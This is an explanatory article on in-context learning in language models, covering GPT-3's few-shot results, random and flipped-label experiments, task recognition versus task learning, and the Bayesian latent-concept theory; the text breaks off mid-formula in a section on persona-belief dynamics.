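# How language models generalise from demonstrations and worked examples

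## What learning from examples in a prompt means

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next piece of text is. In-context learning is a change in the model's outputs caused by examples or other information in its prompt, the text a user gives it, while the numbers that make up the model stay the same. For example, someone who wants reviews sorted into good and bad can type a few labelled reviews, add an unlabelled one, and often get the right label back. Since 2020, researchers have tried to work out how a model gets from a few examples to a rule, and how widely the rule applies.

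### Tokens, weights and training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In most current models these are transformer blocks, a design from 2017, and each block applies attention followed by a feed-forward network. In attention, the model scores the positions up to and including the current one for relevance and mixes in information from them in proportion to the scores. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each scoring differently. The feed-forward network, a small neural network, then transforms the vector at each position separately, so a labelled review at the top of a prompt can affect an answer at the bottom only through attention. After the last block, the model converts the final vector into a probability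 for every token in its vocabulary. To write a sentence, the software repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The model's weights, the numbers inside all these operations, start out random, and training sets them. Pretraining runs the model over a vast body of text and measures its next-token predictions with a loss, $L$: the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training software computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

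$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$ for the step size. Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model by gradient descent on a chosen set of examples. In-context learning skips this update, which is why the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as requiring less computation than fine-tuning.

### What GPT-3 showed

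The name "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The model had 175 billion weights in 96 blocks and was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web. Until then, adapting a language model to a task had usually meant fine-tuning it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put the examples in the prompt, without changing the weights.

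A demonstration is an example input together with the output wanted for it. The query is the new input that the model must answer after the demonstrations. Few-shot prompting uses a handful of demonstrations, one-shot uses one, and zero-shot uses none, only an instruction. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which left room for 10 to 100 demonstrations in most tasks. Later models accept far longer prompts, and many-shot prompting now means dozens to thousands of demonstrations. The terms overlap, since some of GPT-3's "few-shot" prompts held a hundred.

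The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (general-knowledge questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions (general-knowledge questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| Removing stray symbols from between a word's letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word after its letters have rotated | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
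| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

On TriviaQA the few-shot score beat the best fine-tuned systems of the day, while on Natural Questions a much smaller fine-tuned model stayed ahead with 36.6%. GPT-3 has long since been overtaken, but the unevenness of its results is still instructive. Demonstrations cannot supply the answer to an unrelated trivia question, so on TriviaQA the facts must already have been in the weights, and the examples added seven points. Examples took GPT-3 from near failure to two correct words in three on the stray-symbol task, but did not help with backwards words. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model was learning such tasks from the prompt or recognising something from its pretraining data.

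Examples can also convey a format. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, but an ordinary language model has no way to detect that the answer must be a single word. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no demonstrations. When the researchers recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, it scored 72.5% with one demonstration and 86.4% with several. They guessed that models need several examples to recognise the pattern. The same change of format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20%. This fits a broader trend across 42 benchmarks, in which few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did.

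### How much the term covers

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define in-context learning. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) defines it narrowly, as generalising to a new task from a handful of examples in the input. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), the 2020 definition was wider because it included plain instructions as well as examples, and later theory narrowed it to transformers with a next-token objective. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) include any task in which earlier parts of a sequence help to predict later parts, even working out what "it" refers to in a sentence. Under their definition, few-shot prompting is a narrow case in which the context consists of parallel pairs, such as "hello" with "bonjour", "thank you" with "merci", and "goodbye" with a blank.

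The broad interpretation is useful in practice because demonstrations are rarely the only influence on a model's output. The prompt's layout, any accompanying instruction and the everyday meaning of the labels also affect it, so an experimenter has to hold these constant to attribute a result to the examples.

An ordinary machine learning classifier is a function $h(x)$ that takes an input and returns a label, and training fixes it for one task. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) defines an in-context predictor as a function of both the demonstrations $D$ and the query $x$, which can be written $f(D, x)$. Swapping every label in the prompt changes $D$, so the answer may change too, even though $f$ and its weights stay the same.

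### Six reviews and two rules

Suppose a prompt contains these six demonstrations and one query. The prompt includes only the reviews and labels; the middle columns are for the reader.

| Review | Sentiment | Subject | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dumplings were crisp and full of flavour. | positive | food | 1 |
| Best bowl of noodles I have had this year. | positive | food | 1 |
| Warm bread, generous soup, a lovely lunch. | positive | food | 1 |
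| The plot fell apart after twenty minutes. | negative | film | 0 |
| Two hours of wooden acting. | negative | film | 0 |
| A dull sequel that nobody asked for. | negative | film | 0 |
| A gripping thriller with a superb ending. | positive | film | ? |

The thriller gets a 1 if the label tracks sentiment, but a 0 if it tracks subject, with 1 for food and 0 for film. Both rules fit all six demonstrations. The rule "the first three reviews get a 1 and the rest a 0" fits too, which is one reason experimenters shuffle the order.

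The example adapts one from Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, who had the subjects the other way round: praise for films, complaints about restaurants. To read off the model's answer they compared the probabilities of the two labels as the next piece of text and took the larger:

$$f(D, x) = \underset{y \in \{0,1\}}{\arg\max}\; p_\theta(y \mid D, x)$$

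The six reviews can't settle which rule is right, so if the model favours one, the reason must come from outside the demonstrations. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same examples equally well. It depends as much on how the model learns as on the model itself. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that a model can generalise differently from the same information depending on whether it receives it through the prompt or through fine-tuning.

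Si and colleagues measure the bias directly. Call the two candidate rules $h_1$ and $h_2$. Every demonstration satisfies both, and every test input is one on which they disagree, like the thriller. The share of test answers that match $h_1$ is the model's $h_1$-accuracy. With only two labels the accuracies for the two rules must add up to 1, and on a balanced test set a value of 0.5 means no clear preference. (The GPT-3 models in their study leaned strongly towards sentiment.)

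Breadth of generalisation is a separate property. It is how far from the demonstrations, in input, task or situation, the learned behaviour still appears. Two models might both infer that the labels mark sentiment, but one might also label hotel reviews and angry letters correctly while the other manages only text about food and film. A third might answer "1" or "0" to whatever the user types next, which is broader generalisation but not useful.

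### Four distances

The narrowest generalisation is to new inputs of the same kind, such as another positive review of soup or another complaint about a film. To test it, an experimenter collects labelled examples from one source, splits them at random, draws demonstrations from one part and counts correct answers on the other, the held-out set. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 619 experiments from 449 papers, describes such random splits as common practice for decades. A high score does little to show which rule the model has picked up, because the sentiment rule and the subject rule would both score 100% on these inputs.

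Success on a task is also weaker evidence of learning from the examples in the prompt if the test items appeared in the pretraining text. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found 17. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a search by building prompts from random tokens. Each prompt contains a random string, a target token and some random filler, then the same string again, and the model has to produce the target. Such a sequence is very unlikely to exist anywhere on the web.

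One test of generalisation keeps the rule but changes the kind of input, for example from food and film reviews to hotel reviews. Statisticians write the probability of an input $x$ with label $y$ as $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of the input and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the label given that input. Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed. The test measures how much accuracy drops between the familiar source and the new one. Hupkes and colleagues cite sentiment classifiers that learned from reviews of some products and then faced reviews of products launched later.

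The thriller example also counts as learning from examples in a prompt, but its six demonstrations do not determine $p(y \mid x)$ for a positive film review. Accuracy is therefore undefined until the experimenter specifies the intended rule. If no rule has been specified, $h_1$-accuracy is the honest measure to report.

The mismatch can also be in the demonstrations. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) sets up prompts in which $K$ of $M$ demonstrations have altered inputs but correct labels, and raises the ratio $K/M$. These demonstrations can hurt performance even though they are correct. The paper's explanation is that the model may treat the shared surface pattern as part of the rule and apply it to ordinary queries. If all three food reviews had been in capital letters, the model might have treated capitals as a reason to answer 1.

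The rule itself may also be new, which researchers test most directly with new combinations of rules. Hupkes and colleagues define compositional generalisation as systematically recombining elements learned earlier to handle new inputs made from them. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this with invented operators in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025). A star in front means "replace each word by its opposite", so `* Dry Lie` gives `Wet Stand`. A hash at the end means "swap the words", so `Sad Less #` gives `Less Sad`. The query `* Rich Humble #` requires both rules, so the right answer is `Proud Poor`. The researchers compared each output with the combined answer and with the answer each rule would give alone, to distinguish outputs that followed only one rule from those that matched none of these answers.

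Models often applied only part of the combination. Across twelve open models, adding demonstrations of single rules generally lowered accuracy on queries that combined them. For Llama-13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of demonstrations per rule rose from 2 to 30. Demonstrations of the combination itself helped, but they also meant the combination was no longer new to the model, so only prompts without them fully test whether a model can combine rules it has seen separately. Most of the twelve were early Llama and Mistral models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger ones. *COGITAO* (2025), which uses visual puzzles, separates new combinations from familiar ones more clearly. It tested frontier models with five examples each and distinguished queries whose combination appeared in the examples from those whose combination did not.

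A combination of transformations can be more or less new to a model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) studies this with strings of letters. One transformation moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, turning APPL into NCCY; another moves the first letter to the end, turning NCCY into CCYN. The test may use the transformations exactly as in training, a new composition of trained transformations, a composition that is only partly familiar, or one with no familiar part. These examples come from training data rather than a prompt, but the same distinctions apply to examples in a prompt.

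There is a theoretical reason to expect models to have trouble with combined tasks. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) analyses an idealised learner that uses the demonstrations to choose among a fixed set of tasks. The learner assigns zero probability to a combined task outside the set, however many demonstrations it sees. It can still perform the combined task in steps if a plan breaks the task into parts that belong to the set and that the demonstrations can identify, but the errors of the steps add up.

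Queries can differ from the demonstrations to varying degrees. At the far end of this range, the query no longer resembles the demonstrations and may not call for the same task. Lampinen and colleagues work at the near end, asking whether a model that has learned a function on whole numbers can apply the same relation to fractions, letters of the alphabet, subway stops or presidents. They report that it can in simple cases, though their illustration is an edited transcript rather than a scored test.

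In the most distant case, the six reviews are still in the prompt and the user asks how to settle a quarrel with a neighbour. That question has no answer key, so the experimenter has to name a trait in advance, such as a one-digit reply, a gushing tone or hostility. The experimenter then asks the same unrelated questions with and without the demonstrations, and has people or another model judge how often the trait appears. The run without demonstrations is needed because the model may sometimes show the trait anyway. A further control uses demonstrations of the same length and layout that lack the trait, which separates the effect of the examples' content from the effect of having examples at all.

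## Recognising a familiar task versus learning a new one

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 was learning tasks from its prompt or recognising tasks it had met in pretraining. Later researchers used "task recognition" to mean using demonstrations to identify a task the model can already do, and "task learning" to mean acquiring from demonstrations a mapping that prior knowledge does not supply. If a prompt labels film reviews "positive" and "negative", the model probably needs only recognition, because its pretraining covered many reviews and the meanings of both words. If the labels are "foo" and "bar", the model has to learn from the prompt which label means praise.

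Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, express the difference as a condition on probabilities. For $K$ demonstrations with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, a model that only recognises tasks satisfies

$$p_\theta\big(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^K\big) = p_\theta\big(y \mid x, \{x_i\}_{i=1}^K, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^K\big)$$

If a model is only recognising a familiar task, its prediction should be the same whether it is given inputs paired with their labels or the same inputs and labels without the pairings. An experimenter could then shuffle the labels among the inputs without changing the prediction. This does not hold when the model learns a new task, because only the pairs show how inputs map to labels.

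An ordinary few-shot score doesn't show whether a model recognised a familiar task or learned a new one. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The model scored 90.4% with only an instruction and 92.5% with eight correct demonstrations, and about nine in ten of its answers were the same in both cases. Even a large gain is ambiguous. On a test of whether two questions are duplicates, the same model's score rose from 40.6% to 78.4%, which could mean either that it learned a mapping or that the examples made the task clear.

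Researchers therefore change the labels in the demonstrations. The table shows the expected results for two idealised models on a two-label task, one that only recognises tasks and one that only follows the input-label pairs in the prompt.

| Labels in the prompt | Recognition only | Pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | high | high |
| Random | high | about 50% |
| All flipped | high | near zero |
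| Meaningless but consistent | about 50% | high |

The scoring for flipped prompts still uses the true labels, so a low score on them means the model followed the prompt. When the labels are meaningless symbols, the right answer is the symbol the prompt assigned to the class.

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct label in each demonstration with one picked at random from the task's own labels. They tested six language models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still generally beat prompts with no demonstrations.

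The paper's twelve models are six models, each used in two ways. The direct method compares the probabilities of the labels given the input, and the channel method compares the probabilities of the input given each label. The two largest models, including GPT-3, were tested on only six of the datasets, so the evidence is strongest for models that were small even by 2022 standards.

If correct pairing contributed so little, something else in the demonstrations had to account for the gains. Min and colleagues altered one ingredient at a time:

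- Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences from another body of text cost 3 to 16 points in most set-ups.
- Replacing the label set with random English words cost 5 to 16 points under the direct method. Under the channel method it cost at most 2, probably because the model there never has to produce a label.
- Removing the pair format, so that the prompt held only inputs or only labels, left performance close to that of an empty prompt or below it.

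The most extreme case was MetaICL, a small model with extra training on prompts containing examples. Using the direct method, it kept 95% of its classification gain when the demonstrations were random sentences with labels chosen at random from the right set, so neither the inputs nor their pairing with labels could have taught it the task.

Min and colleagues concluded that, on a strict definition of learning, the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt. They also suspected that in-context learning may fail when a model has not already learned the mapping from inputs to labels in pretraining, but their experiments don't establish this. They used standard language benchmarks, where a familiar mapping was usually available. When they replaced the labels with random English words, they assigned the words to inputs at random, so those prompts contained no new mapping to learn.

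### When correct labels matter

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, returned to the question with 17 classification datasets and slightly different prompts and scoring. They varied the percentage $s$ of demonstrations with correct labels and fitted a straight line to the accuracy $y$:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

The slope $\beta_1$ measures sensitivity to label correctness. It averaged 0.309 across the datasets in this set-up, so making half of the labels wrong would lower performance by about 15 points. Sensitivity varied widely, from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset, where the open model GPT-J performed as much as 80 points worse with all-wrong labels than with all-correct ones.

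Part of that loss may come from a change in label frequency. In a dataset where one label is much more common, corrupting the labels also changes how often each one appears in the prompt, and models respond to that frequency. With balanced labels, sensitivity on such datasets was still substantial, averaging 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J.

Sensitivity to wrong labels was lowest on tasks that the models could hardly do. If a model performs near chance with correct labels, wrong labels can't lower its performance much, so including these tasks pulls the average drop towards zero. The small average drop in Min and colleagues' results is therefore weak evidence about in-context learning in general. They also noted that GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on one dataset of financial news.

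Yoo and colleagues also wanted to know how much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from having the right labels. They defined a ratio,

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{none}}}$$

where the three scores come from prompts with correct labels, random labels and no demonstrations. If a model scores 50% with no demonstrations, 80% with correct labels and 74% with random ones, the ratio is 6/30, or 0.2. Both this ratio and the sensitivity fell when the prompt described the task in more detail. That is what one would expect if demonstrations partly serve to identify the task, since a description does the same job.

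The two teams also disagree about method. Min and colleagues object that the other team estimates the effect of random labels partly from prompts in which every label is wrong. This matters because prompts with only wrong labels differ in kind from prompts with random ones.

### No evidence and contrary evidence

Take sixteen reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative". If the labels are random, about eight agree with the usual meaning of the words and eight contradict it. The demonstrations then favour neither the familiar mapping nor its reverse, and a model loses little by ignoring the pairs and relying on what it knows. If all sixteen labels are flipped, every demonstration supports the reverse mapping. A model able to learn from pairs now has a consistent rule to follow, and the better it follows the rule, the worse it scores against the true labels. So the same model can shrug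 off random labels and still collapse under flipped ones. (Theories that treat the model as updating beliefs about a hidden task predict this too.)

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the flipped-label experiment on five model families from OpenAI and Google. They used 16 demonstrations per label and flipped a growing share of the labels. On two-label tasks, flipping half the labels is the same as assigning them at random. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no flipped labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped; reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. Accuracy for Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Small models' accuracy barely changed, and often stayed at or above 50% even when every label was flipped.

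GPT-3's result was in between. Its accuracy fell to chance but no lower, even in the version with 175 billion weights, so the demonstrations had stopped it from using the familiar mapping without teaching it the reverse. Size therefore does not fully explain the results. PaLM and GPT-3 also differed in their training, and the sizes of several of the OpenAI models are not public.

Always-wrong labels did little harm in some of Min and colleagues' tests, which seems to contradict the flipped-label study. With these labels, MetaICL kept 92% of its gain in classification, and GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice. Both models are small by the standard of the flipped-label study. Multiple choice also differs from sentiment classification because picking a wrong option for each question doesn't define an alternative rule. In classification, where wrong labels can form a rule, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points.

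Meaningless labels test task learning more directly, because recognising the task no longer tells the model which symbol to print. Pan and colleagues compared correct labels, random labels and abstract symbols on 16 datasets, using three model families of up to 175 billion weights. They drew a new assignment of symbols for every prompt, having found that even "0" leans towards "negative" in models trained on ordinary text. (The six reviews with labels 1 and 0 would be open to the same bias.)

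With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, was about 10 points above chance after eight examples. With abstract labels, small models mostly did worse than with random real labels, and extra examples didn't help them much. The largest models improved steadily with more examples, and with 16, GPT-3 and Meta's 66-billion-weight OPT model did as well as they had with correct labels. These results suggest that even small models can recognise a familiar task from a few examples, and that larger models and more examples add little. Learning a new task seems to need a larger model, which then keeps improving with more examples.

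Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced real labels with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar". Performance fell a lot in small models but only a little in large ones. Only the largest models could do some of the tasks. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance at 8 and 62 billion weights and well above it at 540 billion.

How much a model learns in these experiments is debatable. It may already distinguish praise from complaint and need to learn only which symbol stands for which, a single yes-or-no fact in a two-label task. Pan and colleagues concede that models may be mapping the patterns in the prompt back to concepts from pretraining, which would make their "task learning" an advanced form of task recognition. Their results give this some support, since accuracy with abstract labels rose more slowly on judging whether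 one sentence follows from another than on sentiment, where the underlying distinction is easier.

Experiments on training and on model internals suggest that the distinction is still worth keeping. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities to recognise a familiar task and to learn a new one compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning is worse when they compete more strongly. In small transformers, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies a separate circuit for each ability. The recognition circuit can also handle new tasks if the network is large enough and its training data diverse enough.

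### Instruction tuning and newer models

Most people now use instruction-tuned models, which have been fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as instructions. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. Instruction tuning improved results when the labels were "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at the smallest size. But it made the models follow flipped labels less, and no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance even when every label was flipped. This is probably because instruction tuning uses sensible labels throughout, which rewards models for relying on the labels' ordinary meaning. Instruction tuning doesn't always have this effect, since text-davinci-002, which followed flipped labels best, belongs to OpenAI's instruction-tuned InstructGPT family.

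A different kind of fine-tuning can reverse this effect. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) fine-tunes models on demonstrations whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so the models must infer what each label means from the prompt. The resulting models followed flipped labels much better than instruction-tuned ones did, and scored clearly above chance on some datasets. The fine-tuning data contained no flipped labels, which suggests that the models had learned a general ability to infer label meanings from the prompt.

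Krishna Kumar repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, eight flipped demonstrations lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 92.5% to 47.4%, so the model followed the reversed rule about half the time. When the three labels of an inference task were rotated instead of swapped, the model gave the true label 58.9% of the time and the rotated one 27.0%, close to its behaviour with no demonstrations.

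The paper's main result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because the measure counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible. The claim that small models cannot flip their labels is also too strong. The experiment stopped at eight demonstrations while accuracy was still falling, and Wei and colleagues had used 32 on two-label tasks. Still, prompting does seem to be a weak way to reverse a familiar meaning. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" in a task about whether a walk returns to its starting point, and prompting alone did far worse than methods that changed the model's weights.

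In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested prompts in which every demonstration has the same label, using six open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. After eight descriptions labelled "cat", the models' accuracy on descriptions of dogs was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the prompt had a balanced mix of labels. With a single "dog" label among the eight, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose to 42%.

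Answering "cat" every time is a reasonable response to such a prompt, since "always say cat" fits all eight examples. A more informative test replaced the labels with a random mix of five nonsense words. Like random real labels, these carry no information about cats and dogs, yet the models did not go back to the familiar answer. They put 42% to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Random labels in Min and colleagues' experiments may have been harmless partly because the right words were still among the labels.

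Liu takes the result as evidence against the belief-updating theories, arguing that a learner that updates its beliefs should treat varied nonsense labels as uninformative. But the labels still carry information about which words can serve as answers, and a learner that also updated its beliefs about that would produce much the same result.

Larger models have had fewer such tests. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) covers models that take images as well as text, with up to 235 billion weights and prompts of up to 32 demonstrations. It concludes that demonstrations can help these models overcome expectations from training. The prompts balance the labels wherever possible, which guards against the frequency effect that complicated the hate-speech results. These newer label experiments use only open models, so the behaviour of the leading closed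 models remains unsettled.

### Memorised text or a general procedure

Recognising a task from pretraining is different from having memorised its answers. Niu and colleagues tested for memorisation with random-token prompts, in which the model has to repeat a string it cannot have seen before. They used several Llama models and the Pythia models, an open series from 14 million to 12 billion weights. With strings and filler of ten tokens each, Pythia scored 51.8% at 160 million weights and 99.3% at 410 million. Every larger model was also near perfect, and memorised text can't explain these scores.

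Niu and colleagues found that the models they tested copied rare tokens from context less accurately than common ones. Some researchers had described in-context copying as a symbolic procedure that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeats what came next, whatever the tokens are, but such a procedure should work equally well for common and rare tokens. Niu and colleagues estimated how common a token is from its position in the vocabulary, where common tokens tend to come early. For the largest Pythia model, the correlation between vocabulary position and accuracy was −0.76. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training and then levelled off.

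Small changes to the task also reduced accuracy more than would be expected if the model were following a symbolic procedure. Inserting ten random tokens into the string, different each time the string appeared, cut the largest Pythia model's accuracy from 99.9% to 70.7%. In another task, the model saw four-token sequences and had to give the token at a fixed position. Its accuracy was 77.8% for the first position and 90.1% for the last, but only 22.4% and 29.7% for the middle two, about the same as guessing among the four tokens. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy also dipped for the middle positions.

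Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation and less than a symbolic algorithm. Their argument against memorisation is stronger than their argument against a symbolic algorithm, because a model could run a general copying procedure and still sometimes fail to find a match if training has left rare tokens with imprecise vectors. Repeating a string may also be a familiar task even when the tokens are new to the model, since ordinary text is full of repeated names and phrases.

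A task with an arbitrary rule comes closer to requiring a model to learn something new. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) described each input by attributes that were each low, medium or high, and labelled it using a hidden rule, such as one requiring one attribute to be high and another to be low or medium. Each prompt had 100 or 200 demonstrations, and the researchers checked that only one rule fitted them. Four open models of 24 to 72 billion weights often predicted the labels of new inputs accurately, but did poorly when they had to state the rule. The rules they stated tended to include irrelevant attributes and allow too many levels.

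High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the exact rule, even when it can't have learned the answer in pretraining. A nearly correct rule gives the right label on most inputs, so a model using one could easily score well with only 32 test inputs per rule. A model may also use a rule that it can't state. Fine-tuning the models both to state rules and to predict labels made them much better at stating rules without making their predictions worse. The improvement extended to rules that combined the attributes in ways absent from the fine-tuning data.

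## Learning from examples as updating beliefs about hidden concepts

Demonstrations may help a model identify a task by serving as evidence, and Bayesian inference is the standard rule for weighing evidence. It starts with a probability for every possible explanation, then raises or lowers each one according to how well it predicted the evidence. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that next-token training can lead a language model to behave as if it followed this rule, although nobody programs the rule into it.

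### From documents to prompts

A short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and it remains a biography throughout. Xie and colleagues represent this consistency with a latent concept, a hidden variable that governs the whole document. In their simplified model of how text is written, an author draws a concept at random, with some concepts more likely than others, and then writes token by token with probabilities that depend on the concept.

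The model receives only the tokens. It can predict the next one better if it uses the earlier ones to infer the hidden concept, such as whether the document is a biography or a recipe. The best possible predictor of such documents must therefore give the same probabilities as a procedure that infers the concept and then uses it, though it need not contain a separate part that does the inferring.

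Suppose the model now receives the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". Each line is typical of a biography, so each raises the probability of the biography concept, and "Polish" becomes the most likely continuation. A post from the Stanford AI Lab calls this "locating" a concept.

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the output and $c$ for a concept. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts:

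$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

Here $p(y \mid c)$ is the probability of the output for this query if $c$ is the right concept, and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability of the concept given the prompt. If a model put 90% on the sentiment rule and 10% on the subject rule after seeing the six reviews, it would give the thriller a 1 with probability $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$.

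The weights $p(c \mid x)$ are posterior probabilities, meaning probabilities after the evidence. Bayes' rule builds them from the prior $p(c)$, which is the concept's probability before the prompt, and the likelihood $p(x \mid c)$, which is how probable the prompt would be if the concept were right. With two rival concepts, $c$ and $c'$, the rule is easiest to read as odds:

$$\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} \times \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

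The six labels are equally likely under both rules, so the last factor is 1 and the odds do not change. On this account, the model's inductive bias in such a case is its prior. A seventh demonstration could distinguish between the rules. If one label in a hundred is wrong under each rule, a positive film review labelled 1 multiplies the odds in favour of sentiment by 0.99/0.01, or 99.

The likelihood depends on the whole prompt, including the inputs, layout and choice of label words, which helps explain why random labels did little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments.

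### What the proof requires

A prompt of examples is an odd document. In a biography, "German" might lead on to "physicist" but hardly ever to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between examples is a little misleading about which concept is at work. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept $\theta^*$ still wins if each example carries more information than its join destroys. For examples of $k$ tokens, every wrong concept $\theta$ must satisfy

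$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Each term on the left is the correct concept's average advantage, in log-probability, at predicting token $j$ of an example. The terms on the right bound the error from starting each example afresh and from the separator before it. When the inequality holds, the wrong concept's likelihood shrinks exponentially relative to the correct one's, and with enough examples the model's top answer is the best possible. Longer examples help because they add terms on the left without adding boundaries between examples. If two concepts are too similar to satisfy the condition, they also give similar predictions, and Xie and colleagues show that the remaining error falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

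The proof assumes that the model matches its pretraining distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurs in that distribution. It also assumes that the documents come from hidden Markov models, simple generators in which a hidden state changes at random from step to step and emits a token each time. Web text is much messier than this. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

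Xie and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset with five concepts, 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Transformers and LSTMs (an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time) both learned in context after training on it, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. A transformer trained on only one concept did not improve with extra examples. Training on random transitions between tokens also failed to produce in-context learning, even though it covered every possible transition, so the data needed distinct concepts as well as variety.

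In-context learning also failed on prompts from five concepts absent from the training data. Belief updating moves probability among the concepts a model already has, so on its own it is a theory of task recognition. It can explain task learning only if those concepts include general ones, such as "each label stands for one class". Whether a model memorises its training tasks or generalises beyond them depends on how it was trained.

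The theory also leaves out the effect of model size, because it describes an ideal predictor. In one version of the dataset, transformers with 12 and 16 layers predicted ordinary held-out text about equally well, but they scored 84.6% and 88.7% when learning from prompts.

### A formula for changing belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) applies the account to ordinary chat models. Its main datasets cover five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each has 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The prompt contains up to 128 of these questions, answered "Yes" or "No" as the persona would answer them, and the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to the persona's answer to a new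 question. "Yes" fits the persona for half of the statements, so a model can't succeed by always answering "Yes".

They consider two concepts, the persona $c$ and everything else $c'$. Every answer in the prompt fits $c$ and contradicts $c'$. If each of $N$ examples added the same amount of evidence, the logarithm of the odds would rise in a straight line. Earlier studies had found diminishing returns, so the formula lets the $n$th example add evidence in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Summing over the examples gives

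$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{N^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

and the log odds become

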